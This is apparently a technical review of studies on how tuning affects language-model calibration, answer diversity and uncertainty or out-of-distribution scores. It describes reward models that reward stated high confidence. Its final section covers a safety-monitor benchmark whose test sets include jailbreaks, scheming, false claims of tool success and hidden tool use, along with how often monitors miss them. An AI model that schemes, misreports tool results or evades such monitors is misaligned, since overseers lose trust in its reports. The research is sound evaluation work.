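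OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) is usually cited for the claim that RLHF damages calibration, and Xiao and colleagues credit it with the first observation of the effect. GPT-4 could still be fairly well calibrated after RLHF, however. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. At a similar confidence, GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of any one training stage.

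*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama 2 70B before and after RLHF. After RLHF, the model's log-probabilities were generally worse on both calibration error and the area under the accuracy–coverage curve. The latter is the risk–coverage measure with accuracy in place of error, so it too depends on the model's accuracy as well as on ranking.

They also asked five assistants to state their confidence. In the version shown here, an assistant gives four guesses with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability counts as its answer. The alternative score is the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the most common one.

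| Assistant | Calibration error, sampled | Calibration error, stated | Area, sampled | Area, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 25.6 | 6.5 | 75.2 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4 | 21.9 | 5.6 | 82.0 | 81.5 |
| Claude 1 | 21.6 | 15.1 | 78.6 | 66.7 |
| Claude 2 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 76.2 | 71.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion | 26.6 | 10.5 | 70.7 | 64.8 |

*Science exam questions, in percent, from Tian and colleagues. Lower calibration error is better, and a larger area is better.*

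Stated confidence was better calibrated for every assistant, the result later papers cite. But the area shrank for four of the five, by 12 points for Claude 1. Some of that drop may come from worse answers, since the two methods don't always choose the same answer. Even so, the table gives no reason to prefer stated confidence for an alarm.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attribute poorer calibration to instruction tuning rather than RLHF. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on either Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by a GPT model, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They then measured calibration when the model predicted next words, predicted names in Wikipedia text and answered MMLU questions.

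Training on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, and more passes over the data usually made it worse. The researchers suspect the cause is that Alpaca's answers are too similar. The harm was slight when they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Reinforcement learning on top of the Alpaca model did no significant further harm.

That last result is weaker than it seems because Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the reinforcement learning too, and their earlier experiments had shown that LoRA protects calibration. The model was also badly calibrated before RLHF began.

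Mukobi and colleagues got a different result with the same LLaMA model. They measured calibration on MMLU by the mean squared gap between probability and accuracy.

| Starting model | Before | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, base | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
| LLaMA, instruction-tuned | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

*Calibration error from Mukobi and colleagues. Lower is better.*

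SuperHF samples a batch of answers, keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and trains on it with the ordinary next-token loss and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The paper that introduced SuperHF speculates that the ordinary loss is what helps calibration.

RLHF improved the base model's calibration and worsened the instruction-tuned model's. The improvement is weak evidence of how RLHF affects calibration, though, because the preference tuning barely worked on the base model and did not significantly raise its reward. Instruction tuning cut the calibration error by more than half here, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that it usually harmed calibration.

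Zhu and colleagues offer a likely explanation. On MMLU, their model was better calibrated than LLaMA after one pass over OpenAssistant, but became worse calibrated with further training. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer exam questions in the expected format, which improves calibration, but prolonged training on a small set of similar answers makes it overconfident. The net effect depends on the data and the length of training, and neither study supports a general rule about assistants.

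### Newer evidence

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) offers a clean comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, because its Dolly models are Pythia models with instruction tuning added. The models classified sentences from medical abstracts as claiming direct causation, conditional causation, a correlation or no relationship.

| Model | Accuracy | Entropy over the options | Calibration error |
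|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 7 billion | 25.1 | 1.32 | 13.1 |
| Dolly, 7 billion | 24.0 | 0.91 | 36.3 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 23.1 | 1.32 | 14.9 |
| Dolly, 12 billion | 21.2 | 0.53 | 56.4 |

*Accuracy and calibration error in percent, entropy in nats (the maximum is 1.39), from Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues.*

Instruction tuning without preference tuning made the models much more confident but no more accurate. However, all four models performed at about chance. Pythia looked fairly well calibrated because it gave each option roughly the same probability and was right about a quarter of the time. If a base model can't do the task, its confidence doesn't usefully rank its answers, so tuning has no such ranking to destroy.

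Half the sentences in the experiment came from the Pile, the collection on which Pythia was pretrained, and half from abstracts published later. Accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points between the two halves. The difference in entropy was statistically significant for both Dolly models, but with more than 18,000 sentences even a tiny difference would be, and the paper gives no AUROC for telling old sentences from new ones.

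Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied calibration on free-text answers instead of answer letters. They sampled many answers to each question, had another model reduce each one to a short answer, and used the share of the most common short answer as the model's confidence. A semantically calibrated model is right on, for instance, 70% of the questions where this share is 70%.

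One study tested base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Each model answered in a single word, in a sentence, or after writing out its reasoning. Base models were reliably calibrated except when they reasoned first, while instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any of the three styles.

Base models have this kind of calibration without being trained for it. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation assumes that pretraining finds reductions in loss that are easy to learn. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer. This change is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. A model that reasons first often can't predict this,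 because it has not worked out the answer yet.

Reinforcement learning maximises reward instead of minimising that loss, so reducing a model's overconfidence does not increase its reward. According to the theory, nothing keeps tuned models calibrated, though they may still be. The theory is partly conjecture, since only one of its three steps has a full proof.

The argument assumes that each test dataset is a reasonably large part of the pretraining distribution, since correcting a model on questions that hardly ever occur would barely lower its pretraining loss. This matters for OOD detection because there is no reason to expect even a base model to be calibrated on inputs that are unfamiliar relative to the pretraining data.

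*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on one model, Qwen3-4B, with identical data. Supervised training produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. This fits the theory. It doesn't really contradict Zhu and colleagues, because the supervised training here used correct answers to the kinds of questions in the test, whereas Alpaca teaches a model how an assistant writes.

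The DPO set-up was close to a worst case. It used a $\beta$ of 0.05, at which a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. In the arithmetic and trivia pairs, the rejected answer was an empty string, so the model learned to favor a right answer over an empty one but not to tell right answers from plausible wrong ones. Developers' preference data contains real alternatives, so it may damage calibration less.

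The format of a conversation also affects a model's confidence. Instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, according to research that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite. An operator who scores finished conversations with a second model should therefore keep the format fixed, or some of the differences between scores will come from the format.

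There are hardly any calibration figures for current assistants. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the published reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. None of the reports included calibration results, although all gave results on dozens of other benchmarks.

### Reward models that like confidence

Style was a hypothetical source of reward in the bank example. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence is a real one. They took pairs of answers from a benchmark for reward models and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this number, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher number, whether the answer was good or bad, so a model trained on such rewards learns to express high confidence.

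They propose two repairs. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on the better answer of a pair and low confidence on the worse one. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence line, $\bar r$ is a running average of rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If $\bar r = 1$, an answer with $\hat r = 2$ receives an adjusted reward of 2.8 when the stated confidence is 0.9 and 1.2 when it is 0.1. For an answer with $\hat r = 0$, the adjusted rewards are −0.8 and 0.8. Neither repair uses answers marked right or wrong, so the model learns to be confident when the reward model gives its answer a high score, even though high-scoring answers are not always correct.

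Leng and colleagues report AUROC next to calibration error, which few of these studies do.

| Model and test | Calibration error, ordinary RLHF | Calibration error, repaired | AUROC, ordinary RLHF | AUROC, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, science exam, PPO-M | 6.8 | 2.7 | 65.1 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3, common sense, PPO-C | 17.3 | 4.6 | 58.2 | 58.4 |
| Mistral, science exam, PPO-M | 9.7 | 1.1 | 55.0 | 50.9 |
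| Mistral, science exam with reasoning, PPO-M | 11.3 | 3.9 | 57.9 | 65.8 |

*In percent, for stated confidence, from Leng and colleagues. The models answered directly except in the last row.*

In the third row, the repaired Mistral model is almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. It answered 89% of the questions correctly, so it could achieve this calibration by stating about 89% confidence every time. In the last row, the same repair to the same model improved both measures. An operator could not have distinguished these two outcomes from the calibration error alone.

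The same results include a comparison before and after ordinary RLHF, which comes closest to testing the fifth premise. For Llama 3 answering directly, calibration error fell on four of six datasets, contrary to the paper's summary, while AUROC fell on five. Higher accuracy can produce this pattern, because a model that always states high confidence becomes better calibrated when it is right more often. Across both models, AUROC fell in nine of twelve comparisons, by at most 3.8 points. It had little room to fall, because it was between 50% and 61% before RLHF, when stated confidence already did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

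### Which repairs would help an OOD score

Xiao and colleagues tested ways to improve calibration in four models that had been through RLHF or DPO. Their main method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the preference-tuned model on 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions from three datasets, paired with the correct answer letters. They tested it on other questions from those datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in the training.

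| Model | No repair | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu, 8 billion | 19.5 / 12.1 | 11.3 / 6.8 | 2.4 / 6.9 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 14.2 / 8.5 | 6.0 / 2.2 | 3.8 / 3.3 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 15.6 / 13.3 | 6.7 / 11.6 | 5.4 / 2.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 20.1 / 13.2 | 8.0 / 9.9 | 6.5 / 4.2 |

*Calibration error in percent, on questions from the training sets first and on ARC-Challenge second, from Xiao and colleagues.*

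These models are not typical, because Xiao and colleagues chose them for their poor calibration. They left out Meta's official Llama 3.1, which was decently calibrated in their tests even after post-training.

Temperature scaling improved calibration everywhere, but for OLMo 2 most of the benefit disappeared on the new dataset. It is almost irrelevant to an OOD alarm because it moves the scores and the threshold together and has no effect on the Mahalanobis distance. It can also reorder some scores, which may help or hurt detection.

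Fine-tuning is more promising. According to Xiao and colleagues, it greatly reduces overconfidence on wrong answers and slightly increases confidence on right ones. That would widen the gap between them and raise the AUROC for detecting errors, but they did not measure AUROC. LLaMA's label probabilities became good detectors of unfamiliar text after Liu and colleagues tuned the model on the labels, so something similar could happen with the answer letters in multiple-choice exams. Both cases depend on a fixed list of options, and Xiao and colleagues leave free text to future work.

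*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trains the calibration parameters and the model together, using an entropy term to reduce overconfidence and the ordinary task loss to preserve the model's ability to discriminate. Preserving that ability would not be enough for an operator whose score had already lost its ranking ability.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) uses "calibration" differently, to mean how closely a model's outputs follow a distribution that the prompt asks for. Training twelve models to sample from mathematical distributions made them spread their probability over ten to a hundred times as many first tokens on open-ended random requests, which directly counteracts sharpening. But spreading probability more widely when someone asks for a random name doesn't make an assistant better at recognising its own mistakes, and the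 higher entropy on such requests could cause false alarms.

If preference tuning added $R/\beta$ to the log-probability of an answer, we can remove it by scoring the answer with the model from before preference tuning. In the bank example, that model still gives "yes" a probability of 0.60. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a related method that uses a pretrained model's calibration to correct the post-trained one, without marked answers. *DiCal* (2026) also corrects confidence after post-training, and it lists methods that read hidden states as the most closely related work. A correction that uses another model or internal vectors can change the ranking, because it adds information that the tuned probabilities lack.

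The operator needs open weights for this, and the answers should be short because a pretrained model may assign a low probability to a long, polite reply for its style alone, regardless of its content about transfers.

The formula also clears up what the ratio between a fine-tuned model and its base model would measure on an assistant's answers. For a model at the optimum of preference tuning,

$$\log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} = \frac{R(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

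For a given prompt, the ratio ranks answers by reward. An operator who used it as an OOD score would flag answers that the reward model scores low, such as blunt ones, even when the request is familiar. This problem does not arise when the ratio is computed on the prompt, because the reward applies only to what the assistant writes.

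## Loss of variety among sampled answers after preference tuning

Preference tuning can make one answer far more probable than the alternatives for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. This especially affects semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning among sampled answers and falls to zero when they all give the same answer, whether or not that answer is true.

### Scores that need disagreement

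*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false statements by assistants, gives the usual interpretation of semantic entropy, which is that an answer is probably grounded in fact if the samples converge on one meaning. This inference works only if wrong answers vary more than right ones.

In the earlier example of a customer asking whether a transfer is free, preference tuning raised the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.988. Ten samples would all agree 0.6% of the time before tuning and 89% of the time after it. Whenever they agree, semantic entropy is 0, whether or not the transfer is free. AUROC counts a tie between a right and a wrong answer as half a success, so the AUROC of semantic entropy is exactly 50% on questions where all samples agree.

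Over a whole set of questions, the damage depends on where the ties fall. Let $a$ be the share of correctly answered questions on which all samples agree, $b$ the same share for wrongly answered questions, and $A$ the AUROC on the questions with some disagreement. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}ab + a(1-b) + (1-a)(1-b)A$$

Suppose $A$ is 80%. If the samples agree on 40% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the overall AUROC drops to 60.8%. If they agree on 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, it is 79.6%, almost unchanged. Agreement therefore lowers the AUROC more when it is as common among wrong answers as among right ones.

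Too much variety is also a problem. If ten samples always land in ten different groups, semantic entropy is ln 10 = 2.30 nats for every question, and the AUROC is again 50%.

Token entropy can still differ between questions on which all samples agree. Suppose that after tuning the top answer has probability 0.988 on one question and 0.999 on another. Ten samples will usually agree on both, but the entropy of the choice is 0.065 nats for the first and 0.008 for the second. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) likewise says that token-level confidence can in principle catch a model that is consistently wrong. Experiments are needed to determine whether the small differences that remain after tuning are related to errors.

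### How often the samples agree

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often a model's sampled answers to a question all agree. The main test used a tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the 790 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. The model answered each question ten times at temperature 1, with each answer limited to 40 tokens.

Liu grouped the answers by the Jaccard similarity of their pairs of neighbouring characters, which is the number of pairs two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. "Camel" has the pairs ca, am, me and el, and "camels" adds ls, so their similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. Liu put answers with a similarity of at least 0.4 in the same group.

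All ten answers fell into one group on 40% of the questions. On these questions, semantic entropy necessarily had an AUROC of 50%, while token entropy, which needs only one answer, had an AUROC of 60.3%. On the remaining questions the two were almost equal, at 57.2% and 58.7%.

Liu tested whether tuning was the cause by running the first 200 questions on base and tuned models, including two families with published versions from each stage of training.

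| Model | Questions with one group (%) | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion, base | 1.0 | 9.26 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion, tuned | 28.5 | 3.58 |
| Mistral, 7 billion, base | 0.0 | 9.28 |
| The same after instruction tuning | 1.5 | 8.63 |
| The same after DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0 | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, base | 0.0 | 9.46 |
| The same after instruction tuning | 0.0 | 9.02 |
| The same after DPO and reinforcement learning (Tulu 3) | 0.5 | 9.31 |
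| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, tuned | 5.5 | 7.27 |
| Mistral Instruct, 7 billion | 1.0 | 7.87 |

*Ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions, from Liu.*

The loss of variety in Qwen3 is very large. The base and finished models ran at the same reduced numerical precision, so compression does not explain it. Qwen has not published a version between the two, so this comparison can't show which stage of training caused the loss.

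Liu attributes the loss of variety to DPO, based on the Zephyr models. The evidence is thin, because 1.5% and 4.0% of 200 questions are only three and eight questions. The average number of groups fell by about 0.6 at each stage, so instruction tuning reduced variety about as much as DPO did. In the Tulu 3 family, the average rose after the preference stage, from 9.02 to 9.31. Tulu's developers used preference data from several domains, corrected for a bias towards long answers, and added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Any of these could have preserved variety. Preference tuning evidently doesn't always make a model's answers repetitive, although something in Qwen's training did.

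The base models have the opposite problem. The base Qwen's answers fell into more than nine groups out of a possible ten on average, and their mean semantic entropy was 2.16 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30. Under this grouping, semantic entropy could hardly have ranked the base model's answers either. Liu gives no AUROC for the base models, so these results show a loss of variety but not the loss of discrimination that the fifth premise is about.

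Raising the sampling temperature does not restore much of the variety. In a smaller test with five samples per question, all five answers fell into one group for 62% of questions at temperature 0.3 and still did for 38% at 1.5. Liu also cites a prompting method that recovered about two thirds of a base model's variety. Extra variety is useful for an alarm, though, only if it appears mostly on questions the model gets wrong.

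### What counts as the same answer

These shares depend a lot on how the answers are grouped. For the tuned Qwen3, grouping by character pairs put all ten answers in one group for 28.5% of the same 200 questions. Entailment, the method originally used for semantic entropy, did so for 6% to 9%, depending on the size of the entailment model. Comparing sentence vectors with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.85 did so for 71.5%.

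The contrast is even greater for Mistral Instruct. Comparing character pairs put all the replies to a question in one group on 1% of the questions, whereas two sentence-vector models did so on 78% and 92% of a 50-question subset. For example, when asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, Mistral Instruct replied ten times, in varying words, that they pass through harmlessly, and both vector models put all ten replies in one group. The numbers of groups that the two vector models found per question had a correlation of only 0.03. Liu treats this low correlation as a sign of robustness, since two unrelated models both found a high overall share of questions with one group. But an alarm has to act on individual questions, and the two models agreed on those little better than chance.

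The threshold matters too. According to the paper's appendix, the share for character pairs falls from 59% to 29% as the required similarity rises from 0.2 to 0.6. (The main text has the share rising with the threshold, which is impossible, because a stricter threshold can only split groups.)

The share also depends strongly on answer length. On 50 questions, the tuned Qwen3's share dropped from 32% to 8% when it could write 200 tokens instead of 40. Part of the drop is mechanical, since two long texts are less likely to have most of their character pairs in common. An assistant's normal replies are much longer than 40 tokens, so we can probably infer little about them from the headline figure of 40%.

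Liu suggests that operators sample ten answers to each of their own questions and distrust semantic entropy if all ten fall into a single group for more than 5% of the questions. Nobody has to mark the answers, but the 5% limit means little unless operators also specify the grouping method. Mistral Instruct would pass easily if answers were grouped by character pairs and fail badly if they were grouped by sentence vectors.

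The entailment results also weaken the paper's explanation. Semantic entropy with entailment had an AUROC of about 51% on the 200 questions. If at most 9% of those questions had all their answers in one group, full agreement can't be the main reason for the low score. Liu notes that the entailment models often treated paraphrases as different answers, which would mean the score partly measured wording. In another test, with answers of up to 200 tokens from Mistral Instruct, the entailment version reached 63.9%, so semantic entropy doesn't always fail on tuned models.

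### What happens to token entropy

Along the Zephyr chain, average token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after instruction tuning and 0.776 after DPO. Liu concludes that tuning preserves two thirds of the token entropy while variety between answers collapses, but results from the same three models don't support this contrast. Their average semantic entropy, which measures variety in meaning between answers, fell from 2.17 to 1.90 nats, so it kept 87% of its original value, while token entropy kept only 66%. The two scales are hard to compare because the base model's semantic entropy was already near its maximum, but these results don't show that tuning preserved token entropy better.

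The average level also does not measure ranking. The evidence on ranking comes from the tuned Qwen3, for which no base figures exist. Over all 790 TruthfulQA questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 59.9%, compared with 54.8% for semantic entropy with character pairs. Token entropy scored 57%, 52% and 49% in other runs in the same paper, and the difference is at least partly due to how the answers were marked. For the 59.9% figure, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model judged which answers were right. When Liu compared its judgments with TruthfulQA's own reference answers on 175 questions, they agreed 77% of the time.

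A result this close to chance can hide opposite effects. Token entropy had an AUROC of 65.8% in 12 of TruthfulQA's categories and 39.5% in the other 12, so in those the model was usually more certain when it was wrong. TruthfulQA is a hard test for any such score because a misconception common in the training text can have a high probability at every token.

Token entropy did better on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The tuned Qwen3 solved 84.4% of 500 problems, and the highest token entropy in each solution separated wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 72.4%. Keeping only the half of the solutions with the lowest entropy raised accuracy to 93.2%. However, solution length alone had an AUROC of 84.9%, and adding entropy did not meaningfully improve on that. Liu acknowledges this but argues that entropy is still useful because length does not predict errors on factual questions.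 The GSM8K test included no sampling-based score, so it can't show that token entropy worked where semantic entropy failed. Villani and colleagues provide better evidence for that with GPT-4.1, since they tested both scores on school arithmetic.

### Canopy entropy and the case for tuning

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, object that such comparisons usually ignore length. Tuned models tend to write longer answers, and many measures of variety fall as texts get longer, even if the content is just as varied.

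They picture all the answers a model could write as a tree. At every step the model either chooses another token or ends the answer, and the entropy $H_t$ of this choice measures how widely the tree branches there. Canopy entropy adds up the branching along a whole answer of $N$ steps and averages over answers and prompts:

$$\text{CE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\right]$$

By the chain rule, canopy entropy equals the total entropy of complete answers, including the uncertainty about when they end. Suppose a base model writes 20-token answers with 1.5 nats of entropy per token, and its tuned version writes 150-token answers with 0.3 nats per token. The tuned model's tokens are far more predictable, but its canopy entropy is 45 nats, compared with 30 for the base model. It can write a greater variety of answers because they have more tokens at which they can differ.

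Cheng and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Each model wrote 100 answers to each of 100 prompts in arithmetic, programming, sentence completion and story writing. Entropy per token fell in all twelve comparisons, so they accept that tuning makes models more predictable. Canopy entropy fell in ten. For Gemma, it fell by 88% on arithmetic but rose by 29% on stories.

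Their most interesting result is that semantic diversity rises more steeply with the remaining entropy in tuned models than with entropy in base models. For each prompt, they measured diversity as the average distance between the sentence vectors of the answers. They fitted a regression of diversity on entropy per token, controlling for answer length, task, prompt and model family. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy raised the log-odds of diversity by 0.688 for base models and 2.011 for tuned ones. From a diversity of 0.20, that is a rise to 0.33 for a base model and to 0.65 for a tuned one.

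If this is right, tuning increases the share of a model's token entropy that comes from differences in meaning rather than wording. Token entropy from a single answer would then be a better substitute for semantic entropy after tuning than before, which might help explain why it held up so well in the tests on newer assistants. The regression doesn't quite establish this, because a steeper slope means that diversity changes more for each unit of entropy, not that the points lie closer to the line. Tuned models also had a narrower range of entropies, so a step of one standard deviation is larger relative to their usual variation.

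Even if entropy matched diversity perfectly, it would not reliably detect errors. Samples can all repeat the same outdated opening time for a bank branch, and they can vary harmlessly when a customer asks for a name for a savings account. The regression includes no measure of correctness, and Cheng and colleagues list among their limitations that entropy does not directly capture factuality.

### Base and tuned models compared on errors

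Testing whether tuning harms detection requires computing the same score on a model before and after tuning and comparing the AUROCs. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, did this for two code-writing models on MBPP+, a set of 378 introductory programming tasks. They counted a program as correct if it passed the task's tests, so the correctness labels don't depend on another language model's judgment.

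| Model | Score | Base | Tuned | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder | Average token probability | 52.3 | 50.9 | −1.4 (−9.1 to 6.5) |
| OpenCoder | Average token entropy | 49.2 | 52.4 | 3.2 (−4.7 to 11.4) |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Average token probability | 43.9 | 56.5 | 12.6 (4.5 to 20.9) |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Average token entropy | 44.2 | 56.7 | 12.6 (4.4 to 20.8) |

*AUROC in percent for telling failing programs from passing ones, from Rathnasuriya and Yang.*

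Instruction tuning raised both models' confidence in their failing programs. For OpenCoder, average token entropy on these programs halved, from 0.48 to 0.24 nats. But its confidence in its passing programs rose by a similar amount, and the AUROC barely changed, so the ranking remained about as useless for separating passing programs from failing ones.

Tuning clearly improved DeepSeek-Coder's AUROC, but mostly by correcting the direction of the score, not by making it more informative. The base model was more confident in failing programs than in passing ones, and reversing its score would have given 56.1%, almost the same as the tuned model's 56.5%. The correction still matters to an operator who has no programs marked as passing or failing and so couldn't know that the base model's score needed reversing.

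Rathnasuriya and Yang also tested scores that compare up to ten sampled programs, but only on tuned models. On the same tasks, the best of these scores reached 69.6% for DeepSeek-Coder and 66.0% for OpenCoder, well above token entropy. Samples from these two models evidently still differed in useful ways. For the tuned Qwen coding model, token entropy did better than any of the sampling scores.

On harder tasks, the answers with the highest certainty could be correct less often than average. CodeLlama solved 6.5% of the 1,140 problems in BigCodeBench, a set that relies heavily on software libraries, but none of the 10% of its programs with the highest certainty passed the tests.

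Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) report a more favourable result for tuning in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*. They developed a variant of semantic entropy that adjusts each answer's probability according to how unstable it is, and compared it with five other scores on trivia, reading comprehension, search queries and arithmetic. In an appendix, they remark that instruction-tuned models had better AUROC overall than their base versions.

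The remark covers short answers, mostly from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. It is based on bar charts with no average or margin of error, so it is weak evidence for any particular size of effect. But three of the six scores were forms of semantic entropy, so one would expect the opposite result if preference tuning always ruined sampling-based scores.

### Why the results differ

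Some of the disagreement disappears when the variety of samples is separated from how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A loss of variety can even improve error detection. Suppose a base model's samples never all agree, and semantic entropy has an AUROC of 60% because differences in wording obscure differences in meaning. After tuning, the samples all agree on 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Even if the AUROC stays at 60% on the questions where samples still disagree, the formula above gives an overall AUROC of 73.2%. Liu and Vipulanandan and colleagues could therefore both be right about how tuning affects samples.

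The form of the answers probably contributes to this. Vipulanandan and colleagues observe that base models asked for a short answer tend to drift into incoherent text. This stray text puts answers with the same meaning into different groups, and instruction tuning removes it. The benefit would be greatest on short factual questions, which they tested.

How much wrong answers vary depends on the task. TruthfulQA is largely about popular misconceptions, which models tend to repeat, so samples should agree on a wrong answer more often there than on ordinary trivia. In code generation, two correct programs can look very different, so variety among samples does not necessarily indicate uncertainty about the solution.

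Training recipes and model families also matter, and the studies mostly vary them together. The two chains with published intermediate versions started from different base models and used different preference data. Llama 2's chat models date from 2023, and Qwen3 is much newer. Among the tuned models Liu tested on TruthfulQA, token entropy had an AUROC of 62.2% on the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 49.0% on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, but the models differ in both size and family, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap. Minut and colleagues also found that instruction tuning made the plain logit a worse error detector on Llama and a better one on Mistral.

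The Tulu 3 models would allow a cleaner test because the base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions are all public. Experimenters could sample answers from each version, grade them, and report the AUROC of each entropy measure along with how often the samples agree on right and on wrong answers, which none of these studies did.

The same formula applies to detecting unfamiliar requests, with "familiar" and "unfamiliar" in place of "right" and "wrong". Tuned assistants may have a particular weakness here. Liu points out that commercial models with strict safety filters may give the same refusal every time. If an assistant answers an unfamiliar request with a stock reply such as "I can't help with that", all ten samples agree and semantic entropy is 0, the score an operator would expect for the most familiar requests.

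## Distance and perplexity alarms on assistant conversations

Semantic entropy isn't informative when an assistant gives a stock refusal, but a second model can still check whether the surrounding conversation resembles ones that someone has already reviewed. The tests closest to deployment do this by computing distances and perplexities on prompts or finished conversations. Most use a separate model, so an operator could also apply them to a closed assistant.

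### A benchmark of unforeseen failures

Feng and colleagues tested whether OOD scores help a safety monitor recognise kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training data. Their benchmark has a training set of about 85,000 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe. A language model was instructed to write more or less harmful replies, and a second model judged them. Seven test sets contain failures missing from the training set, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), false claims that a software tool worked, and extreme flattery.

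The monitor has up to three parts, all built from pretrained Gemma 2 or Qwen2.5 models:

1. A guard model, fine-tuned on the safe and unsafe labels.
2. A perplexity model, fine-tuned to predict the safe conversations, including the user's messages.
3. A Mahalanobis distance, fitted on the guard model's final-layer vectors for the safe conversations.

A weighted sum combines the scores:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda \, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

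Feng and colleagues choose the largest $\lambda$ that doesn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations the alarm catches. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the alarm threshold is 4. A conversation with a guard score of −3 and a distance of 60 has a combined score of 3 and passes. If the distance were 90, the combined score would be 6 and would set off the alarm, even though the guard model classified the conversation as safe.

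The threshold lets 1% of ordinary safe conversations set off a false alarm.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| False claims about tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
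| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Average of all eight | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

*Percentage caught with Gemma 2 9B, from Feng and colleagues.*

The averages in the last row are the paper's own and include the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven unforeseen failures alone, the guard catches 31.3%. Adding perplexity raises this to 36.3%, adding distance raises it to 38.1%, and adding both raises it to 39.2%. These gains are modest, and no combination catches even a tenth of the tool deception or the insecure code.

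Allowing more false alarms has a similar effect to adding the distance. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the guard alone catches 44.1% on the eight-set average, about as much as the guard and the distance catch together at 1%. Adding the distance helps more at higher false-alarm rates. It raises the average from 44.1% to 56.3% at a 2% rate, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at 0.5%.

The gain also depends on the model. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, adding both scores raised the average from 29.3% to 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard. With the largest Gemma, adding both raised it only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect their training settings did not suit that model.

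### What the scores miss

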